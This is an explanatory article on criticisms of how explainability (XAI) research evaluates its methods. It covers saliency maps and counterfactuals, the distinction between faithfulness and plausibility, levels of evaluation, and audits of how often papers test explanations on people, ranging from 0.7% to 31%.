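# Criticisms of How Explainability Research Evaluates Its Methods

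## What is explainability research, and how can an explanation be evaluated?

Explainability research, often called XAI (for "explainable artificial intelligence"), develops methods for showing people how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. Many researchers use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. Most of this research concerns neural networks, which turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through layers of small computing units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between those units. A network can have millions of these connections, so even the engineers who built it usually can't tell from their strengths why it labeled one photograph "cat" and another "fox".

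Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms that a human can understand. They took the requirement of human understanding from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who argued that explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. Software that sorts mail by postal code does not need them. But a lender may want a loan model to be fair without having a complete definition of fairness, and no engineer can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. In such cases, a good explanation gives a person a chance to notice problems that no test covers.

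Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat "cat", and an explanation method produces a heatmap over the photograph that is brightest on the ears. People could evaluate this explanation in different ways. One person might accept it because ears are a sensible thing to recognize a cat by. An engineer might cover the ears and check whether the classifier's score for "cat" falls. A psychologist might show volunteers a hundred such heatmaps and test whether they get better at guessing what the classifier will do with the next photograph. These checks measure different things, so the heatmap could pass one and fail the other two.

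### Kinds of explanation

The cat heatmap is an example of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, the usual name is a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described an early way to compute one. Write S(I) for the network's "cat" score on an image I. If S were simply a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

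S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The brightness of each pixel in the map is the size of its entry in w (for a color image, the largest of the entries for its color channels). So a small change to a bright pixel would change the "cat" score a lot. Most people would read the picture as making a broader claim, such as "the network labeled this a cat because of the ears". Other methods attribute outputs to words or to columns in a table, and LIME and SHAP are among the best known.

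Feature visualization is a way to study the network itself, without using a particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the procedure. The researcher picks a unit, starts from an image of random noise, computes which pixel changes would make the unit more active, applies them and repeats. This alone produces mostly fine-grained noise, so researchers add constraints that make the image look more natural. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, as one unit in the article did to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a single optimized image can mislead by showing only one of them.

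An explanation can also describe a single unit in words instead of a picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched units in image networks against a large set of labeled concepts, including objects, textures and colors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) argues that a good description should let a reader tell which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Its example is an imagined unit that is active only for dogs and cats, for which "dog" is too narrow a description and "animal" too broad. But a person who looked only at the images that activate the unit most would have no reason to reject "animal", since they all show animals.

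Counterfactual explanations state how the input would have to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out the inside of the model, because they wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. For the cat photograph, a counterfactual might be the smallest edit that changes the label to "fox".

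Researchers call all of these methods post-hoc because they can work on a network after its training has finished. The alternative is to build a model whose workings serve as the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier that compares patches of a new image with typical parts it learned from the training images and adds up the evidence. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the explanation is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that decisions about bail or medical treatment need models of this general kind, because their explanations are faithful to what the models compute.

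The popularity of these kinds of explanation has shifted. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Feature attribution was a topic of 18% of the papers, while concept-based explanations were a topic of 31%. The concept-based category includes sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features. But about 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners the team surveyed reported using feature attribution, so the heatmap remains a fair example.

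### Faithful, plausible, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two properties of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can also be judged by its usefulness, meaning whether it helps someone do something. It can have some of these three properties without the others.

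If a network was trained mostly on photographs of cats on rugs and has come to rely on the rug, a heatmap that highlights the cat's ears is plausible but unfaithful. This can easily happen because saliency maps tend to trace edges whatever the label. Rudin showed a photograph of a husky whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Researchers demonstrating a method usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see whether the maps for other labels look similar.

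A heatmap that highlights the rug, on the other hand, would be faithful to the network but look wrong. Someone who sees it may conclude that the explanation method is broken when the fault is in the network. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell which of the two is at fault by looking at the heatmap.

An unfaithful explanation can even be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case with text, which carries over to images. Imagine a method that highlights random patches of the animal whenever the classifier is right and random patches of wall whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the output when the heatmap looks silly, and they make better decisions. Yet the highlighted patches have nothing to do with how the network arrived at its label. (Such a method would need to know when the classifier is wrong, so nobody could build it as described, but any weaker link between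 nice-looking heatmaps and correct outputs would have some of the same effect.)

Finally, suppose the network does rely on the ears. The heatmap is then faithful and plausible, but it is still of little use to someone who wants to know whether the network will recognize a cat with folded ears. It shows the location that mattered, but not whether the network relied on the shape, the fur or the contrast with the background.

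Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

Rudin disagrees with Jacovi and Goldberg about how faithful an explanation must be to the model it explains. They start from nearly the same premise, that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out and will sometimes be wrong. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and because nobody knows which cases those are, people should not rely on it when the stakes are high. Matching the model's predictions is not enough either,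 because a simple rule can do that while using quite different information. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They also think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a network component that weights parts of the input, which was considered inherently interpretable until several experiments cast doubt on it.

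### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely they approach real use. Their scheme has become the standard vocabulary of the field.

| Level | Who does what | Typical example | For the cat heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts carry out a real task | Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help | Staff at an animal shelter use heatmaps to catch wrong labels in their database |
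| Human-grounded | Lay people carry out a simplified task | Participants pick the better of two explanations | Volunteers predict the classifier's label |
| Functionally grounded | A computer calculates a score, with no participants | A program measures how few features a model uses | A program blanks out the ears and records the fall in the "cat" score |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it costs the most because participants such as doctors are expensive and have little time. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essential parts of the task and allows a larger pool of participants, but it is further from the real use. Functionally grounded evaluation costs little enough to run thousands of times.

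Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that functional metrics, which avoid the expense of testing with people, are most appropriate once the class of models has been validated, for instance through human experiments. Presenting a sparser model as more interpretable therefore relies on earlier evidence from people that sparsity helps. They also considered functional metrics appropriate when a method is too immature to test on people or when such a test would be unethical. Their general rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim to help doctors should test with doctors or on a closely related task, while those who claim only to optimize a given score may report the score.

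The condition makes sense for sparsity, which stands in for ease of understanding, but how it applies to a faithfulness score is less clear. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people cannot confirm that a heatmap is faithful, so no human study could validate such a score as a measure of faithfulness. A human study could instead test the separate claim that people understand a model better when the score is higher.

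### Forward simulation and controls

Forward simulation is a common human-grounded test in this literature. Participants see an input and predict the model's output. They are scored against what the model does, even when the model is wrong, so if a classifier labels a fox "cat", the correct answer is "cat". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs.

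Such an experiment usually begins with a learning phase, in which participants see examples along with the model's outputs, and ends with a test phase on new examples whose outputs are hidden. Designs differ on whether participants also see explanations during the test. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for running these tests, omits them at that stage because they would reveal the label. For example, if a heatmap outlines two pointed ears, a participant could correctly answer "cat" without having learned anything about the network.

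In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation on screen while participants predicted an AI's answers. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a small peak or valley hidden among random ups and downs, and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each curve. A heatmap marked the stretch of curve that determined the class, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. They had 20 training rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. There was no actual AI. The researchers had fixed the classes in advance, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap looked like, which nobody knows for a real network.

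The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and shifted the highlighted stretch by a different amount in each. People who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the classes correctly. Those who saw heatmaps with only 55% of the highlighted stretch in the right place predicted 52.5% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The 69% average combines some participants who did very well with others who stayed near chance.

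Prediction accuracy must be compared with a control group's to show whether an explanation helped. Suppose volunteers who have studied heatmaps correctly predict the cat classifier's label 90% of the time. If the classifier is right on 95% of photographs, a volunteer could do better by ignoring the heatmaps and naming the animal. The control group sees the same photographs and outputs without the heatmaps, and the benefit of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

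Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how large the problem can get when language models replace human participants. They chose test items so that the model under study was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. Language models given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes, presumably because some items lead everyone to the same mistake. Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra items on which the model errs, since those show what is specific to the model.

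Comparing people who see explanations with people who see none can be misleading, because people may try harder or feel more confident simply because there is a heatmap on the screen. Some experimenters therefore give the control group a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no real information about the model. Tests without participants need a comparison too. If a program blanks out a cat's ears and the "cat" score falls, that means little if blanking out an equally large patch of rug lowers the score just as much. For studies with experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a more demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task.

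## What do the critics say is wrong?

Critics say that many explainability papers lack comparisons like these because researchers trust what they see. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relies too heavily on intuition. A researcher looks at a heatmap, or at the images that activate a unit most strongly, and feels that they understand the network. Leavitt and Morcos thought that this habit could create an illusion of progress, and that in some cases it already had.

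Critics say researchers too often assume, without checking, that an explanation method faithfully represents the model and that a single example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. Suppose a heatmap of a cat photograph highlights the ears. To conclude that the classifier recognizes cats by their ears, a researcher must assume that the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels and that it treats other cat photographs the same way. Either assumption can fail without the other. The heatmap could be right about this photograph while the classifier relies on whiskers or rugs in most of the others.

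### Why intuition can fail

Leavitt and Morcos used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to show how badly intuitions can carry over from familiar cases. In one dimension, most values lie near the center, and in two, the distribution looks like a hill with its peak in the middle. These cases naturally lead people to expect, wrongly, that most points also lie near the center in higher dimensions.

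That expectation is wrong. Suppose a point x has d coordinates, and each comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the center is

‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

Each term averages 1, so the sum averages d, and for large d a typical point lies about √d from the center. The standard deviation of the distances stays near 0.7 however large d becomes, so nearly all points lie in a thin shell. Morcos and Leavitt (2021) included the case of 10,000 dimensions in slides for a tutorial with the same title as the paper. In that case, about 95% of points lie between 98.6 and 101.4 from the center.

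The density is still highest at the center, as in the bell curve, but the region around the center has very little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ, which has about 3,000 digits when d = 10,000. So practically no sample resembles the center, even though it seems the obvious choice to represent the distribution.

Neural networks work in spaces of this kind. Even a small color photograph, 100 pixels by 100, consists of 30,000 numbers. The Gaussian is only an analogy and doesn't prove anything about any explanation method. Leavitt and Morcos turned to experiments on saliency maps and single units for evidence about those methods.

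### Five impediments

Leavitt and Morcos listed five things that hold the research back, starting with a lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would refute it, a standard they took from the philosopher Karl Popper. They gave the example of the claim that units selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody can test this, because nobody has specified what being a foundation means. Vague claims mislead because every result seems to fit them. If a researcher claims that a heatmap method "gives insight into the classifier", a heatmap that highlights the cat's ears in a photo supports the claim, but so does one that highlights the rug, because the researcher can say the method has uncovered a flaw in the classifier.

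Researchers also build on some principles without verifying them. Suppose a unit responds to cats and almost nothing else. The network might use this unit to recognize cats, or the unit might have little effect on the output and the network might instead combine weak signals from hundreds of less selective units. An ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what changes, could help tell these possibilities apart. If nobody does one, other researchers may develop better ways of finding cat units without knowing whether cat units matter.

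Leavitt and Morcos see visualization as another impediment, although they consider it extremely helpful for exploratory research. A picture can make viewers feel strongly that they understand, no matter how inaccurate it is, and viewers who feel this way have little reason to run an experiment that might prove them wrong. Pictures also tend to show individual examples, which encourages viewers to generalize from one case.

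The fourth impediment is a lack of quantification. Networks that differ only in their training settings can have very different properties, so a pattern found in one may be missing from another. A few visualizations can't show how common a pattern is or how often it would appear by chance. Morcos and Leavitt compared visualization without measurement to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot.

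Finally, researchers often fail to test explanations on people. This criticism applies to methods meant to give people explanations they can act on, and Leavitt and Morcos called for controlled experiments to test whether those methods help. Without such experiments, the only judges of an explanation may be the method's developers, who know what the colors in a heatmap stand for and what the method leaves out. A doctor seeing the heatmap for the first time may know neither.

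Leavitt and Morcos encouraged researchers to start from intuition and turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Their argument does not imply that every heatmap is wrong. An untested explanation may be right, but nobody can know yet whether it is.

### Earlier and later critics

A hypothesis is falsifiable only if its terms have definite meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already complained that "interpretability" lacked one, and that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it might have a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

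One of Lipton's examples was the popular claim that linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks. This is true if "interpretable" means that mathematicians can prove training will reach a unique solution. The claim can be false if the word means that a person can work through the whole calculation, because nobody could work through a sum with many thousands of terms but someone might manage a compact network. Even a single weight can mislead. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immune systems.

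Lipton also warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised discrimination. This critique is in one respect more fundamental than Leavitt and Morcos's, because Lipton argued that neither better algorithms nor better experiments will be enough if researchers have formulated the wrong problem.

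Some of these habits are common across machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how researchers present speculation as explanation. Its example is batch normalization, a popular technique for training networks. The technique's inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but they did not define this term precisely enough for anyone to check the claim. Other researchers then repeated the explanation as a well-known fact, although some work suggests it may be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the field's rapid growth, overstretched reviewers and the appeal of media attention were partly to blame, though they labeled this as speculation. They also included their own papers among the bad examples.

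Five years later, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complained that parts of the field were still ignoring this kind of criticism. They caricatured the typical paper as one that calls models black boxes, says people need explanations in order to trust them, presents some mathematics and attractive images, and then wins on a benchmark its authors made up. In their view, the most serious mistake is to propose an explanation method without a purpose. For example, a counterfactual that involves being younger doesn't help a rejected loan applicant get the loan next time, but it may be exactly what they need to contest the decision as age discrimination, so no single score could rank explanations for both purposes.

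Benchmarks in the rest of machine learning usually compare a model's answers with known correct ones, but there is generally no known correct explanation to compare with, which complicates the call for quantification. Freiesleben and König wrote that a benchmark becomes "advertisement space" when researchers choose a property, optimize their method for it, and then compare it with methods that other people designed for something else.

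They also argued that not every explainability paper needs a human study. Researchers first have to decide what counts as an explanation of the thing in question, which they can do with conceptual analysis and mathematics. Without such a theory, they would have an unlimited number of candidate explanations to test. Leavitt and Morcos asked for human experiments only where a method is meant to help people, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it looks.

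Freiesleben and König were more forgiving than other critics about methods such as LIME and SHAP, which researchers have manipulated into giving almost any explanation they wanted. They argued that such a method isn't wrong, because it correctly describes one aspect of the model. This defense holds for a narrow claim about how small changes to the pixels would alter the score, but not for the broader claim that the network relied on the cat's ears.

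By now there are dozens of position papers about what is wrong with explainable AI. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, objected that many of them are too vague for researchers to know when they have fixed the problem. The three used decision theory to be more specific. Many methods compute an explanation z from an input x and the model's prediction f(x):

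z = E(x, f(x)).

An ideal decision-maker who has the model's input, and already knows how it relates to the outcome, would learn nothing more about the outcome from an explanation derived only from that input. Such an explanation can help only people who miss some of the information in the input, such as a doctor who overlooks a detail in a scan. Whether it helps them depends on the person and the decision, so researchers who specify neither can't say how useful their explanation is.

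### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz and colleagues gave the argument its current form in 2026. They think the field developed methods before it had clear objectives and criteria for evaluating them, and that this makes it hard for results to accumulate. Feature attribution still has no agreed formal definition. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior on similar inputs. Its user must choose what counts as similar, but it is unclear what that choice means for the explanation. Two engineers could choose differently, get different heatmaps for the same cat picture, and have no principled way to decide which is better. Tests of faithfulness may not settle the question either, because they measure different things and a method can pass one and fail another.

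Srinivas (2026), one of the team, traced the paper in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* to a workshop that several of its authors organized in 2023 to showcase practical applications. Surprisingly few researchers submitted any. Srinivas wasn't sure whether the field had made any quantifiable claims about models that had held up. Computer vision, by contrast, had ImageNet, an image classification challenge on which everyone agreed that a better score meant progress.

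Moshkovitz and colleagues want foundations to take priority, though they do not want researchers to stop developing methods. One of the objections they discuss is that the field may be too young for foundations. If many existing methods are broken, researchers might do better to discard them and try new ones than to build a theory around them. They reply that foundations include goals and evaluations for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. This is a good reply, because calling a method broken requires some criterion, but a narrow criterion may be enough. Rudin's husky example, in which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, casts doubt on those maps without any general definition of an explanation.

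Another objection is that quick empirical work is useful now, while foundations could take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues' own survey gives this some support, because 26 of the 34 respondents said that explainability methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But the team cautions that people who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Fifteen of the 34 also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The team responds that strong foundations may bring larger advances in the long run and save researchers from dead ends, but they give little evidence for this prediction.

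Lipton and Steinhardt had a better answer to a similar objection in 2018. They conceded that speed sometimes matters more than rigor. Their example was the breakthrough ImageNet paper of 2012, which combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. Still, they thought that in many cases rigor would take only a few extra days of experiments and some more careful writing. This is convincing when rigor means stating a testable claim or adding a control, but less so when it means running a study with doctors.

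The remaining objection is that theory often follows methods. Deep learning researchers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why, and explainability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning's predictions measurably improved on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability research lacks a clear empirical signal of progress. This difference is real, but it supports only part of their program. Deep learning could progress without a settled theory because researchers could measure whether a method worked. The comparison is therefore a good reason to agree on evaluations first, but a weaker reason to insist on formal definitions.

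Some researchers would dispute that there is no signal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) listed cases in which studying networks had led to better ones. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that set the standard on ImageNet. Successes like this are measured by the new model's accuracy, so they show that explanations can help engineers improve networks, but they are not evidence that a heatmap helps a doctor or a loan applicant. Potts wanted the field to remain "creative, chaotic", but he also urged it to do more deep theoretical work, so he does not entirely disagree with the critics.

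Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods whose developers claim they are useful to particular groups of people. They exempt research on model internals when its main goal is scientific understanding. This exemption makes sense for the demand that explanations be useful, but not for the demand that claims be falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos used research on single units as one of their two case studies, and a claim about what a unit does must be possible to refute even if nobody outside the laboratory ever uses it.

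## How many papers test their explanations on people?

Critics complain that researchers rarely test explanations on people, and at least five teams have checked this by counting papers. Their headline figures for the share of papers that include such tests range from 0.7% to 31%, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg reviewed a workshop's short reading list. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Keane, Kenny and colleagues surveyed papers on counterfactuals, while Nauta and colleagues read papers that introduced any kind of explanation method. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database. For the fifth count, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 conference papers.

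| Audit | Sample | How the team found papers | What counted as a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers with something to evaluate, from a list of 23 | Reading list on a workshop's website | Evaluation with data from human behavioral studies | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 papers on counterfactuals, 100 of which present a method | Two earlier reviews plus newer papers | Any user study | 36 of 117 (31%) |
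| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, 2014–2020 | Title search at twelve conferences, then reading | User study of the explanations | 22%; another 33% had only anecdotal evidence |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers | Search of titles and abstracts; the team read 253 | Any human experiment that tests the method | 128 papers (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine learning conferences | Keywords in abstracts, then a language model | The paper claims to include a user study | 11% |

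### Counts based on reading

Miller and colleagues called their survey lightweight and meant it only as an illustration. They chose the workshop's reading list, for which the organizers had asked researchers to send in related papers, because they had not compiled it themselves. Of the 23 items, they left out a survey of cognitive science and judged five others off topic. Three more were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the remaining 14 used data from human behavioral studies.

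Suh and colleagues later made this result sound worse than it was by describing the 23 items as workshop papers and stating that none included any empirical testing. Fourteen papers are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 12% to 55%.

Keane and colleagues started from two earlier reviews of counterfactual methods and added 48 methods that those reviews did not cover. Of the 36 papers with a user study, only 25 tested the specific method that the paper proposed. The others asked more general questions, such as whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation. Only seven papers compared one method with another. (The abstract says that 21% of the methods had been tested on users, which seems to be 25 divided by all 117 papers. As a share of the 100 papers that present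 a method, it is 25%.)

This gap matters because developers of counterfactual methods rely on assumptions about what people want. For instance, they usually try to change as few features as possible. Keane and colleagues found direct tests of this idea from only one research group. Participants in those tests rated explanations that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed one.

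In a broader survey, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences and read the main text of those that fit. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those recruited domain experts, so only about 5% of all the papers tested a method on the kind of people who might use it at work. The team did not read appendices and may have missed some studies there. Still, this is probably the most reliable of the larger counts, because people read the papers.

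### Where the 0.7% comes from

The lowest figure has attracted the most attention. It comes from Suh and colleagues, who spent three months refining their searches with a professional librarian. They searched only titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database that covers published papers and preprints. Their first search was for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation "XAI". It returned 18,254 papers in English, excluding reviews.

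Their second search kept only papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253. Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people, while 109 had not. These counts give two very different percentages:

128 / 18,254 ≈ 0.7%

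128 / 237 ≈ 54%

Suh and colleagues selected the 237 papers by searching for words about testing, but they treat them as the papers that make claims about humans. That would mean almost half of such claims go untested. If an abstract included the claim that a heatmap helps doctors but none of the search phrases, the search missed the paper. The search could also include a paper that mentioned "human feedback" used only to train a model. So the 54% mostly measures how well the search terms picked out human studies, and it can't be used to estimate how often researchers test what they claim.

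A bigger problem with the 0.7% is that the team counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human study without reading them. The search terms would catch "user test" and "user interview", but not "user study" or "participants", which are among the most common ways to describe such work. A paper whose abstract used only those missing terms was counted as untested. Other papers may report a study in the text but not in the abstract. Better search terms could only have added to the 128, so 0.7% is a minimum for these 18,254 papers.

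The figure is also lower because the 18,254 papers include some that use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these papers probably don't need a broader human study, since experts can check the discovery itself. They think such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them.

Other searches suggest how far the real number might be above this minimum. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyzed 607 explainability papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, and considered most of the studies poorly designed. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, included "user study" and "user survey" in their search terms and collected 220 papers from before August 2022, even though they left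 out studies with five or fewer participants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) covers 97 core papers from a five-year period. The totals evidently depend a great deal on the search. If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, but this is only a rough indication because the two teams searched differently.

Suh and colleagues anticipated objections to their search by arguing that even if they had missed nine out of every ten human studies, the true figure would be only 7%. The arithmetic is right, and 7% would still be low for a field whose purpose is to make models understandable. But the error could be more than tenfold. The shares in the other audits are 15 to 45 times as high as 0.7%, though those audits covered narrower and often more selective sets of papers.

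Suh said in an article about the study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%. That guess would have been about right for papers on counterfactuals. Nora Smith, the librarian, said in the same article that whether a paper used human evaluators should be an easy question but "gets messy real fast".

### A language model as auditor

Moshkovitz and colleagues avoided the problem with abstracts by giving papers to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first selected papers from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". They then used the model to identify which of these were mainly about explaining machine learning models, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that remained.

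It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. About 17% proposed a new metric, more than claimed to include a user study. About 4% simulated a user study without human participants.

The team asked the model only what the papers claimed, because they did not trust it to judge whether a test was any good. The 56% therefore includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as strong ones. To check the model's answers, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions about the papers and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Because the pool had 20 different questions, the sample probably included only one or two about user studies.

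There is some reason to think the model was more than 88% accurate on this question. If it had misclassified 12% of the papers without a user study, those errors alone would account for roughly all of the 11% it reported. A user study is also fairly concrete and so easier to identify in a paper than a formal definition of explainability. The 11% is probably about right, but a difference of two or three percentage points is too small to rely on.

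### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation reflects real differences between fields. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not include. They also applied the same questions to papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and ACL 2025, a conference on language processing, and got about 19% at each for the user-study question. These samples seem to have been small, because the percentages for that question and the questions next to it all fit totals of 26 and 56 papers. The 19% would then be five papers at one conference and eleven at the other.

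Medical researchers have easier access to at least one group of experts. In *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 18 of 62 studies (29%) reported validating their system through feedback from physicians. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 studies, and the share that tested explanations on people depends on what counts as a test. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies (46%), but only 16 (26%) had a reader study, in which clinicians assess cases or model outputs in a structured way. Asking an expert whether a heatmap looks reasonable tests only its plausibility, which is a much weaker test than a reader study in which clinicians assess cases with and without the heatmap.

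Papers that apply existing methods seem to test their explanations on people less often. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 application papers from 2016 to 2022 that described their models as explainable or interpretable. Most had used SHAP or LIME. In 152 of the papers (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all. So at most 19% included a human study, and the true share is probably much lower, since many of the evaluations were computational. Such papers are numerous in databases like Scopus but much rarer at the conferences that Nauta and colleagues searched. The rate of human studies is therefore probably lower across the whole literature than at those conferences, even after correcting the search terms.

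Auditors also disagree about what counts as a human study. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) excludes experiments in which a person or a simulation stands in for the AI. That rule would exclude the wavy-curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, although the experiment tested whether people learn from explanations more carefully than most. Suh and colleagues would accept a simple opinion poll in which people judged the method.

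The share of papers with human studies also depends on which papers are counted. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, which are the ones most in need of a test. Moshkovitz and colleagues also included papers that analyze existing methods or study the inside of networks. Many of those papers were not meant to help a user, so a low share of human studies is a weaker criticism of them.

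The evidence suggests that about 10% to 25% of explainability papers at the large AI conferences test their explanations on people. The share is somewhat higher for counterfactual explanations and in some areas of medicine. Nobody has a good estimate for the literature as a whole, but the share is almost certainly above 0.7%, and several percent would fit both the 607 known studies and the poor record of application papers. The critics are right that most papers do not test their explanations on people. This is true in all of these counts, so their point does not depend on the 0.7% figure.

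### Has the share changed over time?

More researchers are running human studies. Peters and Carman found 46 papers with such studies from 2020 and 84 from 2021. But the field has also been growing quickly, so the share of papers that include one may not have risen.

Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers testing explanations on people stayed near 20% from 2016 to 2020. Over the same years, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. So researchers evaluated more, but mostly by computing scores. For counterfactuals, Keane and colleagues reported that the share of papers with user studies was falling because new methods were appearing faster than tests of them.

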